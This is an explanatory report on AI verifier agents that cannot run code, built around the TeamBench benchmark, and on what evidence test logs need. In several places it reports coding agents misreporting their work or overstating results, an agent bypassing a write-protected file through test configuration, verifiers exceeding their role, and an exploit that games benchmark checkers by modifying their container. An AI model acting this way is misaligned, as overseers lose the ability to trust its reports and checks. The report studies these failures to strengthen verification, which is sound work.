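# Verifier agents that cannot run code: the evidence they need and how their reviews can undo correct work

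## The verifier's role, its access rights and what it reads

A verifier is an AI agent that judges whether another agent's work meets the requirements of a task. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a file reader or a command line, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Developers often split software work among several agents, so that one plans, one writes the code and one checks it. In some of these pipelines, the verifier is allowed to read every file but not to run anything. It must decide pass or fail from the requirements, the code and the saved output of any tests the coding agent ran.

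A verifier that can only read code can see that a function is missing, that a setting has the wrong value, or that the code handles some case in a way the requirements forbid. It is harder for it to judge whether the program behaves correctly when it runs, because the only record of a run comes from the agent under review. Even so, the verifier's rejection sends the work back, and the coding agent may then change parts that were already right.

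Much of the evidence on verifiers that cannot run code comes from one benchmark, *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). It gives software tasks to teams of three agents: a planner that reads the full requirements, an executor that edits files and runs commands, and a verifier that signs off on the result. Operating-system permissions restrict each agent to its role.

### Why designers withhold rights

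One reason to use a separate verifier is that agents grade their own work generously. In a 2026 engineering post, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes agents confidently praising their own output when a person would have called it mediocre. A second agent was also lenient towards model-written work, but the company's engineers found it far easier to tune a separate judge to be sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work. Their judge could click through the running application as a user would. The need for independence is therefore a reason to use a second agent, but not a reason to stop that agent from running code.

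The reason for withholding write access is clearer. A verifier that can edit may repair the code instead of judging it, and then nobody has checked the final version. To measure how often this happens, Kim and colleagues planned 450 runs on 25 tasks, comparing teams whose roles existed only in the prompt with teams whose roles the system enforced. Enforcement reduced the verifier's attempts to edit code from 256 to 72. The two kinds of team passed about equally often (42.7% and 40.5% of runs, a difference well within noise).

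That is decent evidence that permissions curb takeovers, but the enforced teams also had separate message histories, which may explain part of the effect. Other kinds of role-crossing also increased, with cases of the executor doing the planning rising from 261 to 416. The average share of turns that broke some role rule fell only from 6.4% to 6.2%.

Instructions alone do not reliably make a team follow a rule. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) ran a TeamBench task that allows the whole team 20 commands. Teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, and in four out of five when they could see the running count. They never exceeded it once the harness (the software that gives the models their tools and passes their messages) refused the 21st command.

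Caution is another reason to limit a verifier's access. *Tool Access Control*, a practitioner's guide by Phoenix, recommends giving each agent the fewest tools it needs, partly because reviewers with write access introduce bugs while "fixing" things. His code reviewer can read files, search their text and find them by name. *Create custom subagents*, Anthropic's manual page on adding specialised agents to its coding tool, has one sample reviewer with the same three abilities and another that adds a command line. Both designs are evidently in use. The reviewer with the command line can run the tests, but it can also overwrite files, since a shell command can do that without any editing tool. A designer who wants a strictly read-only reviewer therefore has to sandbox the command line or remove it.

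Kim and colleagues also wanted to measure which agent did which part of the work, so they made sure that no single agent had all three powers: reading the full requirements, changing the workspace and certifying the answer. The TeamBench project site describes the three-role split as evaluation infrastructure, not as a recommendation for products. A verifier could run code in a throwaway copy of the workspace without breaking the rule that no agent holds all three powers, because nothing it did there could alter the submission. Denying execution was a separate choice, and it makes the verifier depend on the executor for every fact about how the code behaves.

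### How TeamBench divides the work

The benchmark has 851 task templates, which a generator expands into 931 instances by varying details such as field names and the location of a bug. The largest group, 650 templates, comes from bug reports in open-source projects such as Django and NumPy. Another 30 are data-science tasks, and 10 adapt public accounts of service failures. Kim and colleagues wrote the other 161. These depend most on the verifier, because their critical constraints appear only in the full specification and not in the executor's short brief or the workspace files. In some tasks, the workspace also contains planted material that is plausible but wrong.

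Each agent runs in its own container, an isolated environment that holds only the folders the agent may use, so no command can reach a forbidden folder. Kim and colleagues set the permissions as follows.

| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specification | read | none | read |
| Brief | read | read | none |
| Workspace (the code) | none | read and write | read |
| Messages between agents | read and write | read and write | read and write |
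| Reports folder (test logs) | none | read and write | read |
| Attestation (the verdict file) | none | none | write |
| Running commands | no | yes | no |

The planner starts a run by reading the specification and messaging a plan to the executor. The planner cannot look at the code. Working from the brief and the planner's message, the executor edits the workspace, runs commands and stores its test logs in the reports folder. It messages the verifier when it considers the work finished. The verifier then reads the specification, the code, the logs and the messages, and closes the run by writing its verdict into the attestation. Afterwards, a grader scores the finished workspace. The grader is a fixed script that runs in its own container.

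As the table shows, the planner never sees the code and the executor never sees the full requirements. Only the verifier, the last agent, can compare the two, so it is the only one that could detect a constraint the planner failed to pass on.

Kim and colleagues give the verifier short instructions. It must check the work independently, go through every requirement, identify violations and produce the attestation. If any requirement is unmet, it must send feedback to the executor and record a fail; it may record a pass only when all the requirements are met. They also remind it that it cannot run commands or change the workspace. The prompt contains no guidance, and no third verdict, for cases where neither the code nor the logs show whether a requirement is met.

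The executor's prompt has a matching gap. It includes instructions to follow the plan, to ask the planner when requirements are unclear and to tell the verifier when the work is done, but none to save test output. Unless the harness or another agent adds that instruction, the quality of the evidence depends on what the executor happens to save.

### One task from specification to verdict

In an invented example, a program uploads a report every night and gives up at the first error. The brief is to make the upload retry. The more exact specification requires the program to retry at most three times, double the waiting time after each attempt, and retry only after a timeout or a "server busy" reply. If the server rejects the file as invalid, the program must stop at once.

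The planner passes on the limit and the waiting times but leaves out which errors should trigger a retry. The executor writes a loop that retries after any error, adds tests, runs them and saves a log that shows twelve tests passing. The log is accurate, but none of the tests covers a rejected file, because the planner never told the executor that rejected files needed different handling.

The verifier compares the specification with the code. It sees that the loop catches every error and that the log contains nothing about rejected files, so it records a fail and tells the executor to make the code retry only after timeouts. The fail is correct, but the instruction is careless because it omits the "server busy" reply. The executor cannot look up the rule, so it does as asked, reruns the tests, saves a new log with thirteen passes and reports back. The verifier sees that the violation is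 gone and records a pass.

Suppose the grader has ten checks. The first version of the work fails only the check on rejected files. The revised version passes that check but fails two that the first version passed, both about a busy server. The verifier found a real fault, but the work is now worse than before. If the verifier had named both conditions in its message, the revised version would have passed all ten checks.

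### Scores and error rates

The partial score is the share of the grader's checks that the work satisfies, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the invented task, it fell from 0.9 to 0.8. The pass rate is the share of runs that satisfy every check, so both versions of the upload program count as failures. Ten runs that each satisfy nine checks out of ten have a mean partial score of 0.9 and a pass rate of zero. A team's work can therefore get much better or worse without changing the pass rate.

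One check in TeamBench's grader tests only whether a valid attestation file exists, and several leading models regularly fail to write this file when working alone. On its leaderboard, TeamBench counts a run as a pass if this is the only check it fails.

The verifier has two error rates, one for false accepts and one for false rejects. A false accept occurs when the verifier passes work that the grader fails, and a false reject occurs when it fails work that the grader passes. The following example uses 100 invented runs.

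| | Verifier: pass | Verifier: fail | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes the work | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| Grader fails the work | 30 | 30 | 16 |

The grader passes 24 of the 100 runs, so the pass rate is 24%. The verifier gave a verdict on 60 failing runs and approved 30 of them, so the false-accept rate is 50%. The false-reject rate is 2 out of 20, or 10%. Kim and colleagues calculate their false-accept rate, 49%, in the same way.

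The false-accept rate is different from the chance that an approval is wrong. In the example, that chance is 62.5%, because 30 of the 48 pieces of work the verifier approved were bad. It would fall if the executor were better, even if the verifier stayed the same. The false-accept rate also depends on how runs without a verdict are counted. Treating them as rejections would mean dividing 30 by 76, which gives a rate of 39%.

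Both error rates also depend on the grader being right. The verifier works from the specification and the grader from a list of checks, so the two can disagree even when the verifier is right. Kim and colleagues audited the 90 tasks on their leaderboard and confirmed that a known solution passes the grader on 58 of them. They had no such proof for the other 32. If a task's grader rejects every solution, every approval by the verifier counts as a false accept. They also planted small faults in working solutions to test whether the graders would catch them. Only nine tasks were eligible, and on seven of those the grader caught more than half of the faults. The grader is a reasonable standard on the audited tasks but a less reliable one elsewhere.

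### How many rounds the verifier gets

The invented task included a second attempt after the first rejection. It is not entirely clear whether TeamBench allows one. Kim and colleagues call their arrangement a "single-pass file-based protocol", and they mark known failure types that need several turns of dialogue as not applicable. Taken literally, this means a run would go from planner to executor to verifier and then stop.

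Other parts of the same paper suggest the opposite. The count of tool calls includes executor steps inside "Verifier-triggered remediation rounds". In one worked example, a broken build that mixes Python, Go and Node, the verifier rejects two intermediate attempts before the team succeeds. The project site also reports ablations, which remove one part of a system to measure what it contributed. According to a note under those results, every condition uses a single model call per role. That cannot be literally true of the runs in which Kim and colleagues mixed models from different companies, because teams in those runs averaged between about 20 and 55 tool-calling turns per session.

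The harness probably runs the three roles once, then allows a limited number of repair rounds if the verdict is a fail. Kim and colleagues state that the harness caps turns, but they don't state how many repair rounds it permits. The harness code, which they have released, should show the number.

The verifier cannot edit the workspace, which is all the grader scores apart from one check on the attestation. In a strictly single-pass run, the verifier's verdict therefore could not change the quality of the work. Yet Kim and colleagues found that mean partial scores rose when they removed the verifier. If the verifier itself caused that difference, and the attestation check did not, the cause has to lie in the repair rounds, because a verifier without write access can affect the code only by persuading the executor to edit it again.

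## What can be decided from code and test logs without running anything

A verifier can check some requirements just by reading the code and test log, but others depend on facts that appear in neither. The paper in which Heng tested the 20-command limit also proves a theorem about which requirements can be checked by reading alone.

### The observation-aliasing theorem

A decision-maker can always choose correctly only if all situations that look the same to it share a correct choice. "Aliasing" means that different situations produce the same observation.

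In symbols, let x be a possible state of the world, C(x) the set of actions that are correct in that state, and Ω(x) what the decision-maker observes. A policy π picks an action from the observation alone. A policy that is always correct, meaning that

π(Ω(x)) ∈ C(x) for every x,

exists if and only if, for every observation y,

⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, where the intersection runs over all x with Ω(x) = y.

To prove this, suppose a policy is always correct. It picks the same action for an observation y whichever state produced y, so that action must be correct in every state that could have produced y and therefore lies in the intersection. Conversely, if the intersection for every y contains at least one action, a policy that always picks an action from it is always correct. Heng acknowledges that the idea is old. Researchers in reinforcement learning call it perceptual aliasing, and proofs about distributed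 computer systems use similar arguments.

A verifier must either pass or fail a piece of work, and exactly one of those verdicts is correct. It can always be right if and only if every piece of good work differs from every piece of bad work in something the verifier can read, such as the specification, code, logs or messages.

Guessing at random does not get around this. Suppose k states look the same and no action is correct in more than one of them. A randomised policy picks each action with the same probability in all k states, so its chances of success across the states add up to at most 1, and in at least one state the chance is at most 1/k. A verifier choosing between pass and fail in two such states can therefore guarantee at most a 1/2 chance of being right. The limit can be lower for the advice that accompanies a fail. If a fault has five possible causes that look alike, and each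 needs a different repair, a verifier that names one repair can guarantee at most a 1/5 chance of naming the right one.

These are worst-case limits. A verifier can be right most of the time by assuming the more common state, but it will still be wrong whenever the rarer state is the real one.

### Two workspaces with the same code and the same log

Suppose that, in the invented program that uploads a report every night, the executor used an outside library to manage the waiting times. It installed the library by hand in its own container but forgot to add it to the project's dependency file, which lists the packages the program needs. All thirteen tests pass, and the log is accurate. The specification requires the program to run on the company's server but does not mention what is installed there.

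The correct verdict is a pass if the server already has the library and a fail if it doesn't, because the program would then stop when it tries to load the library. The verifier reads the same files in both cases. An attentive verifier will notice that the code loads a library missing from the dependency file, but it cannot tell from this whether the server has it.

Outside services cause the same difficulty. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a real case in which a coding agent rebuilt a plugin and tested its start-up against a mock client, a simple stand-in for the real service. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried it, the plugin hung. The test result was genuine, but the test would have passed whether or not the plugin worked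 with the real service.

Environment problems are common in code written by agents. Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, gave three coding agents 50 programming tasks in each of four languages, told them to list every dependency, and then ran each project in a fresh container with little more than the language's basic tools. Projects by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran at the first attempt in 96% of JavaScript tasks and 86% of Python tasks, but only 36% of C++ tasks and 18% of Java tasks. In an earlier study from the same group, *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025), 68.3% of 300 projects ran without manual fixes.

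These failure rates don't measure how often a verifier would be unable to decide whether code works. A good reader could predict some of the failures from the dependency file, and the rates exclude problems with outside services because the 2026 tasks didn't need any. The repairs are more informative. Once Vangala and Malik passed the error messages back, Claude Code fixed all its failed projects. Most repairs by all three agents took one to three rounds.

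### Logs that are out of date or false

If the executor edits the code after saving the test results, the verifier can't tell that the log is out of date unless the log records which version of the code was tested. A fabricated log is even harder to detect. In TeamBench only the executor can write to the reports folder, so a file listing thirteen passes could be real test output or something the executor typed by hand.

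Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. The reports are the agents' own accounts of their work, not raw test logs, so the figure doesn't apply directly to logs. In a separate set of 339 false or unsupported claims, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved and 13.3% misreported an action, a number or the result of a check. Outright pretence may be rarer. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 configurations of coding agents on tasks with a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs, most configurations never both took the shortcut and reported the job as done.

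Not every misleading record is a case of aliasing. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy". The health check showed an older version of the code, so a reader could have caught the error by comparing its version identifier with that of the fix.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the recorded session before it. The detector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, while the same model found 60% when just asked to look for them in the same material. More systematic checking therefore catches many claims that a casual reading misses. But the comparison left out claims that the records could not settle. Of 395 disputed claims that agents had later admitted were wrong or unsupported, Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 because the records did not establish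 the state of the work. A TeamBench verifier does not have the recorded sessions they worked from.

### What more agents and more reasoning add

Heng derives the corollary that a team whose agents only exchange messages, without making new observations, learns nothing beyond what its members' combined observations already contained. Each agent's first message depends only on what that agent has seen, and every later message depends on that and on earlier messages. The team's initial observations therefore determine the whole conversation, so two situations that look the same to the whole team lead to the same verdict. Randomness can vary the conversation, but it doesn't help the team distinguish the two situations.

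A second verifier that reads the same files has no new information, and a vote among five such verifiers adds none either. But a second verifier may catch something the first overlooked.

The executor can run commands, so if the verifier asks which packages it installed by hand, the answer may be new information. But it won't settle whether the server has the library, since neither agent has looked at the server. Under Heng's extension of the theorem to tools, a query helps exactly when its answers can divide the look-alike situations into groups that each share a correct action. Whether running code helps the verifier therefore depends on the environment it can run the code in. Rerunning the thirteen tests in the executor's container would not help, because the library is present there whether or not the server has it. Running the program in a copy of the server would help.

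In Study I, Heng tested the effect of extra reasoning and extra roles. Each task contained a log of 60 events in which three teams changed a shared setting, reverted changes or reapplied them. The model, gpt-6-sol, had to name the version now in force. The last event was one of three operations, each of which led to a different answer. The tasks came in two forms, with 40 tasks in each. In one form the model could see the last event. In the other Heng blanked it out, so the prompt was identical whichever operation had taken place, and a guess had a one in three chance of being right.

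| Condition | Last event visible | Last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 40/40 | 12/40 |
| Medium reasoning effort | 40/40 | 17/40 |
| High reasoning effort | 40/40 | 14/40 |
| Planner and verifier roles | 40/40 | 13/40 |
| Majority vote of five samples | 40/40 | 13/39 |
| Tool that cannot reveal the event | 40/40 | 13/40 |
| Tool that can read any event | 40/40 | 40/40 |
| One sentence naming the current version | 40/40 | 40/40 |

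None of the scores between 12 and 17 is significantly better than chance. The model's stated confidence did fall when information was missing, from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45. In a companion study on 80 new tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 13 and 21 with the event hidden and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored between 0 and 6, while guessing would have scored about 27. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku named the version in force before the hidden event, as if nothing had changed. A verifier that treats an old test log as current makes the same kind of assumption.

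The task design ensured that no method could reliably beat chance without the missing event, so the scores without it are not a finding about language models. The informative results are the drop in confidence and the perfect scores with the event visible. The perfect scores rule out task difficulty as an explanation. Study I cannot show how often real verifiers lack a deciding fact. It also does not show that reviewers are useless, because its planner and verifier worked from the same log, whereas the roles in TeamBench see different files.

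### Missing information and limited reasoning

The theorem concerns only missing information. If a program always behaves the same way on the same input, its code, the exact version of every dependency, the configuration and the test inputs together determine the outcome of each test. With enough patience, a verifier that can read all of these could work out the outcome line by line, so the only remaining obstacle is limited reasoning, which can be a large one. According to *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026), leading models often infer what code is meant to do but struggle to reconstruct what happens when it runs. The theorem does not address how accurately models judge code by reading it, which has to be measured.

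A verifier can sometimes find missing information by reading another file. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short function that saves the address of a list of numbers, overwrites a record with zeros and then returns the first number in the list. The function returns zero if the record contains the list itself, but it may return something else if the record contains only the list's address, because the numbers are then not overwritten. The function alone doesn't show which is true, because the record is defined elsewhere in the code. A TeamBench verifier could read that definition, but it could not check what is installed on the server.

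Liu and colleagues treat a fragment of code as standing for all the complete programs it might belong to, including their libraries and environment. A claim that the code always works must hold in every realistic program of this kind, while a claim that it can fail needs only one realistic program in which it does. It is hard to decide which programs are realistic. They discuss an AI-generated report of a memory error in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The error could occur only if another function returned a malformed string, which the real function does not do. A verifier that allows for such remote possibilities can find grounds to reject almost anything, but one that assumes nothing in the environment will ever fail will approve the upload program.

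A short addition to the specification can often remove the ambiguity. If the specification stated that the server has only a standard Python installation, the verifier could fail the upload program by reading only the dependency file.

A stronger model helps when the verifier's reasoning is the problem. It should be better at tracing code, spotting an undeclared library and finding the relevant definition. It can't deduce what is on a server it hasn't seen, although it may be better at noticing that this information is missing and asking for the command that would provide it. More informative logs help when information is missing, provided that they record the fact that decides the question.

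If the verifier still cannot get the fact, it needs an action that is acceptable in both situations. Heng mentions stopping or escalating, which avoids a wrong decision but leaves the task unfinished. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a separate impossibility result: a system can still be safe if it takes only actions that are acceptable under both possibilities, or if its design has already ruled out the dangerous one. A TeamBench verifier can only pass or fail work, so a cautious one has to fail anything uncertain. That prevents false accepts in ambiguous cases, but it also rejects good work and can prompt needless changes to it. Requesting one specific test run could supply the missing fact without changing the code.

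## What a test log must contain to support a verdict

A passing test log supports a verdict only if the verifier can tell which code the tests ran on and which faults they would have caught. Suppose the executor saved this log after its last change to the invented upload program:

```
$ python -m pytest -q tests/test_upload.py -k "not slow" | tail -n 1
13 passed, 2 deselected in 0.41s
exit code: 0
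All retry requirements verified.
```

Only the last line of the log is false. The program now retries after a timeout, but the specification also requires it to retry when the server is busy, and it does not. A verifier that trusts this log will approve the program.

Six pieces of information would make such a log usable. If one is missing, the reader can draw a false conclusion.

| What the log needs | False conclusion if it is missing |
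|---|---|
| The exact command, exit code and full output | The whole test suite ran and passed |
| The version of every file tested | The result applies to the delivered code |
| Proof that the run came after the last edit | Nothing has changed since the tests passed |
| For each requirement, a test that would fail if the program broke it | The program meets every requirement because the tests pass |
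| Who wrote the tests | The tests follow the specification, not the executor's understanding of it |
| Who produced the record | The run happened as the log describes |

### What ran, and on which files

The command in the sample log leaves out tests with "slow" in their names. The summary shows that two were left out, but not what they check. In an upload program, they could easily be the tests that wait for a real timeout.

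The verifier also can't tell from the exit code whether the tests passed. A program returns this number when it ends, and zero normally means success. But the command passes the test output to `tail`, which keeps only the last line. By default the shell reports the exit code of the last program in the chain, here `tail`, so the log would show zero even if every test had failed.

Full output matters for failures too. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had AI verifiers write tests for three small services. Their harness called every test function without arguments, so any test that needed arguments crashed on every program, including the correct one, and the harness recorded the crash as a failure. Tests that crashed this way made up 282 of the 323 verifier tests that Sion and April had first counted as invalid. In one run the coding agent refused to change its program because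 the error message showed that the test call itself had crashed, which the word "failed" alone would not have shown.

In TeamBench, the executor receives the output, error messages and exit code of every command, but it may save only some of this for the verifier.

The sample log also doesn't show which files were tested. The usual remedy is to record a hash, a short string computed from the files' contents that changes when they change. A verifier that can't run commands can't compute a hash, so the harness would have to record the hashes of both the tested and the delivered files. For a small program, the log could include a copy of the tested code for the verifier to read and compare with the code in the workspace.

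The hash has to cover more than the source code. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that could not edit a write-protected source file, so it put a replacement implementation in the test configuration. A test that passed after that could have been testing the replacement instead of the delivered code. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) recommends recording at least the agent or model, the version of its context, its tool calls, any dependency changes and manual edits, and the build and test environment. For the upload program, such a record would reveal the undeclared library in the test container.

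If the tested and delivered files have the same hash, and the hash covers everything that affects the result, the verifier doesn't need separate proof that the run came after the last edit. Timestamps are weaker evidence. TeamBench's reading tool returns a file's contents, so a time in the log helps little unless something else records when each file last changed.

A log can also go out of date even if the code stays the same. Wang and Liu require a new check whenever a relevant project fact changes. If the company changed its rule for busy servers, earlier test results would no longer support a pass.

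### Whether a test would notice the fault

The sample log doesn't name the thirteen tests, but the verifier can open the test file and see that they cover the retry limit, the waiting times and the rejected file. None of them covers a busy server. That test would have failed, because the program doesn't handle a busy server as required. The number of passes can't show that the test is missing, but a list of each requirement and its matching tests would.

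A record of a test failing when it should is better evidence than the test's name, because a test can call a function without checking the result. The executor could run the new rejected-file test on the first version of the program, where it should fail, and then on the revised version, where it should pass. Mutation analysis, which Kim and colleagues used to audit their graders, extends this by counting how many planted faults the tests catch. Someone else has to run the analysis, but a read-only verifier can use the results.

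Sion and April include such evidence in what they call a Verification Contract, which a person approves before coding begins. For each requirement, the contract lists specific claims that a test could disprove and the evidence each claim needs. Their example is a service in which users may read only their own documents. One claim is that no request by one user ever returns another user's document, whether directly, in a list, through search or in an export. The required evidence includes tests of whole sequences of requests, and the tests must also catch every fault planted in the access checks. The contract also lists unresolved questions, such as whether an administrator may read everything. Sion and April did not test the contract itself; the verifiers in their study worked directly from the specifications.

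### Who wrote the tests

The executor of the upload program never learned that a busy server should trigger a retry, so it had no reason to test that case. When the same agent writes the code and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding. Sion and April give two more reasons not to rely on a builder's own tests. An agent that works until its tests pass may satisfy the tests without satisfying the specification, and even an agent that understands the specification tests only the cases it thinks of.

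Sion and April's preregistered study found evidence that a builder's own tests leave cases untested. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each of three services five times and wrote its own tests. The same model, with a fresh context, then acted as verifier, writing tests from the specification before seeing the code and adding more after reading it. Sion and April ran both sets of tests on versions of the services containing 46 planted faults. The builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average, and the verifier's caught 95.4%. The verifier's tests did better on 11 faults, the builder's did better on one, and they tied on the other 34 (p = 0.006).

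In one service, the builder correctly tied two kinds of identifier to the user rather than the login session, but never tested this. Its tests missed both corresponding faults in all five runs, while the verifier's tests caught them in six of the ten cases.

All 15 programs the builder delivered were correct, so the study found gaps in the tests, not bugs that would have reached users. The advantage also disappeared on one of the three services. A verifier using GPT-5.5 caught 85.1% of the faults, the same as the builder's tests. That comparison used only one pair of models, so it can't show whether the provider or the model's ability made the difference.

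The result still supports using tests that the executor didn't write. A read-only verifier could send the executor a test to run, but the executor would then know exactly what the test checks. Sion and April avoid this by telling the builder only which input failed, what the program did and which claim it violated.

### Who produced the record

A TeamBench log is only the executor's own account of a run. The harness already handles every command, so it could easily save each result in a folder that the executor can't edit. The verifier would still not need permission to run code.

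The test environment must also be trustworthy. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks. The official checkers ran their tests in a container that the agent or its patch could modify, and relied on the output. Recording that output accurately would not have prevented the exploit. The harness needs to run the tests in a fresh container, with test files and settings that the executor can't change.

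With these changes, the record for the upload program might look like this:

```
Recorded by the harness. Agents cannot edit this file.
command:          python -m pytest -v tests/
exit code:        1
files tested:     7c1e09 (fresh container)
files delivered:  7c1e09
stop on rejected file    PASSED   failed on previous version
retry when server busy   FAILED   test written by verifier
14 other tests           PASSED
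```

This record supports a fail verdict and shows which rule the program breaks. Because the harness has run a test for the verifier, having the record is close to being able to run the code.

### Where published proposals disagree with a log-only design

Wang and Liu would accept the executor's evidence for some changes. Their table lists the minimum evidence for each level of risk. A small, low-risk, easily reversed change needs a test that gives the same result each time, a record of where the change came from, and a command that reproduces the result. An executor's log could contain all of this, although a read-only verifier can't run the command. A data migration also needs a test on representative data and a rehearsed rollback. High-risk payment or authorisation code needs independent verification.

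The upload program probably belongs in the lowest category, and its thirteen tests could meet that category's standard without covering a busy server. A separate part of Wang and Liu's framework links each claim about the software to its own evidence, which would expose the gap. They also distinguish independence of context, criteria, responsibility, and model or method. A TeamBench verifier has its own context and judges by the full specification, but has no independent method of testing how the program behaves. The framework is a sensible checklist, but Wang and Liu present it as theory still to be tested and call the evidence levels illustrative.

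Sion and April are stricter and don't accept the builder's tests as sufficient at any level of risk, which rules out a design where those tests are the only evidence of how the program behaves. Their alternative, independent verification by the same model, used between 67,000 and 126,000 extra tokens per program, depending on how much of the process it included. It also produced false alarms. With the full process, a rule that blocked release whenever any verifier test failed would have stopped a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. Fixing the harness fault reduced this to eight, and counting only valid tests reduced it to two.

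Veritas is a harness in which a coding agent writes a checking program before anyone has attempted the task. The coding agent first receives a list of the evidence that the program will be able to see. The program must compare the environment before and after the attempt to judge any requirement that this comparison can settle, and may use the attempting agent's messages and tool calls only for things the comparison can't show. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so, but the database will show whether the booking still exists. If no available evidence can settle a requirement, the program must mark it as unchecked.

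A TeamBench verifier can follow part of this rule by trusting the code over the log when they conflict. But the saved files don't directly show how the upload program responds to a busy server. Checking programs written with Veritas can detect such behaviour on some tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks, they run their own tests on the repaired code.

Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven ordinary coding harnesses, all using the same model. They scored agreement with the benchmarks' official verdicts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Veritas scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks, against 0.73 for the best alternative, and 0.47 against 0.39 on command-line tasks. These gains are modest and may not come from the evidence rules alone, because Veritas also used a library of domain rules and general advice on writing checks. Preferring recorded state to the agent's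 account could have mattered only on the customer-service tasks, because the checking programs never saw the agent's messages on the other three benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues scored by execution.

Kim and colleagues suggest that tools for checking, or attestations that must include evidence, might reduce false accepts. They don't defend relying on the executor's logs as the best arrangement. Requiring evidence would make it harder for a verifier to just repeat the executor's claim, but if the executor still wrote the evidence, its origin would still be in doubt.

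### How well agents' own checks support their claims

Agents nearly always check their work, but a check that finds no error is weak evidence that the work is correct. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents on TerminalBench2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Language-model judges marked the point where each agent first had a complete solution and recorded whether its later checks found an error. Luo and colleagues then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official checker.

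The agents checked their solutions in 99.53% of these runs but detected only 61.43% of the wrong solutions. The solution was wrong 92.65% of the time when a check reported an error, but right only 51.52% of the time when it reported none. A failing result is therefore much more informative than a passing one, provided the test itself works.

The averages imply that about 30% of all first solutions were correct, compared with 52% of those with a clean check. The figure for finished work may well be higher, because the agents later fixed many of their errors, and accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. The results come from one agent framework, depend on the judges' labels and leave out runs that Luo and colleagues could not replay reliably.

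Chen and colleagues asked only whether an agent that said it had verified its work had run a relevant check. They counted the claim as supported only if the check ran on the delivered files after the last change to the source code. They did not accept an unsupported claim even when the code was correct.

Qwen3-Coder-30B attempted 102 repair tasks under each of five environment faults, such as a read-only file system. It did 510 runs with an ordinary harness and 510 with one that reminded it of the evidence that it was stuck. In the initial phase, unsupported claims of verification fell from 13 to 5 of 510 with the reminders (p = 0.035). If the agent asked for help, the harness repaired the environment and let it continue. Over the complete runs, unsupported claims rose from 22 to 32 of 510 with the reminders, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.156).

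The reminders therefore did not clearly make agents' claims more reliable. They did lead more agents to ask for help, so 217 runs continued after a repair, compared with 83 under the ordinary harness. The additional continued runs gave agents more chances to claim success, which may explain the higher total. Neither p-value is adjusted for the study's other comparisons. A single AI reviewer judged the claims, and it could see the aggregate results.

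These are shares of all runs, including those in which the agent never said it had verified anything, so they understate how often a claim lacks support. A follow-up with other faults gives a rough rate per claim. The reviewer examined 74 of 240 claims and found 56 supported and two contradicted. It could not decide on the other 16, more than a fifth of the 74. The examined claims were a selected subset, so the proportions may not hold for the rest.

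Agents also leave gaps when they describe their work to others. In a larger experiment, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 3,149 requests for human help. Almost all fully described the obstacle, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, including what it had and had not verified. Chen and colleagues recommend asking for this information explicitly. An executor's instructions could likewise ask for each item a test log needs.

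### Making the harness rerun the tests

A harness can also rerun a check when the verifier gives its verdict. This establishes which command ran, when it ran, on which version, and who recorded the result, but not whether the check covers every requirement.

Heng tested a rerun requirement on TeamBench with gpt-6-sol. The harness accepted an attestation only if the verdict was a pass and a rerun of the task's visible check succeeded. On a task that involves turning a specification into tests, ordinary teams produced bad attestations in all five runs, while teams with the rerun requirement did so in two of five.

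With so few runs, a drop at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The same harness also enforced the team's limit of 20 commands, so the rerun was not the only change. Another group of teams saw the same live information about the run, but the harness enforced neither the limit nor the rerun. These teams produced bad attestations in three of five runs, only one more than the teams with the rerun requirement. In a later experiment, Heng gave the verifier its own quota of six command runs, so the verifiers here may not have been limited to reading. The rerun requirement is promising, but these results are too weak to show how much it helps a read-only verifier.

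## How often verifiers give the wrong verdict

Kim and colleagues compared the verifier's verdict with the grader's in 1,083 TeamBench runs. Verifiers accepted 384 of the 778 submissions that the grader failed, a false-accept rate of 49.4%. They rejected 20 of the 305 that the grader passed, a false-reject rate of 6.6%.

The runs come from the experiment that mixed models from different companies. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini filled the three roles in all 27 combinations, and each team attempted 25 tasks three times. The three models' error rates differ widely.

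| Verifier | Failing work accepted | Passing work rejected | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140 of 233 (60.1%) | 0 of 98 (0%) | 140 of 238 (58.8%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87 of 113 (77.0%) | 16 of 86 (18.6%) | 87 of 157 (55.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 157 of 432 (36.3%) | 4 of 121 (3.3%) | 157 of 274 (57.3%) |
| All three | 384 of 778 (49.4%) | 20 of 305 (6.6%) | 384 of 669 (57.4%) |

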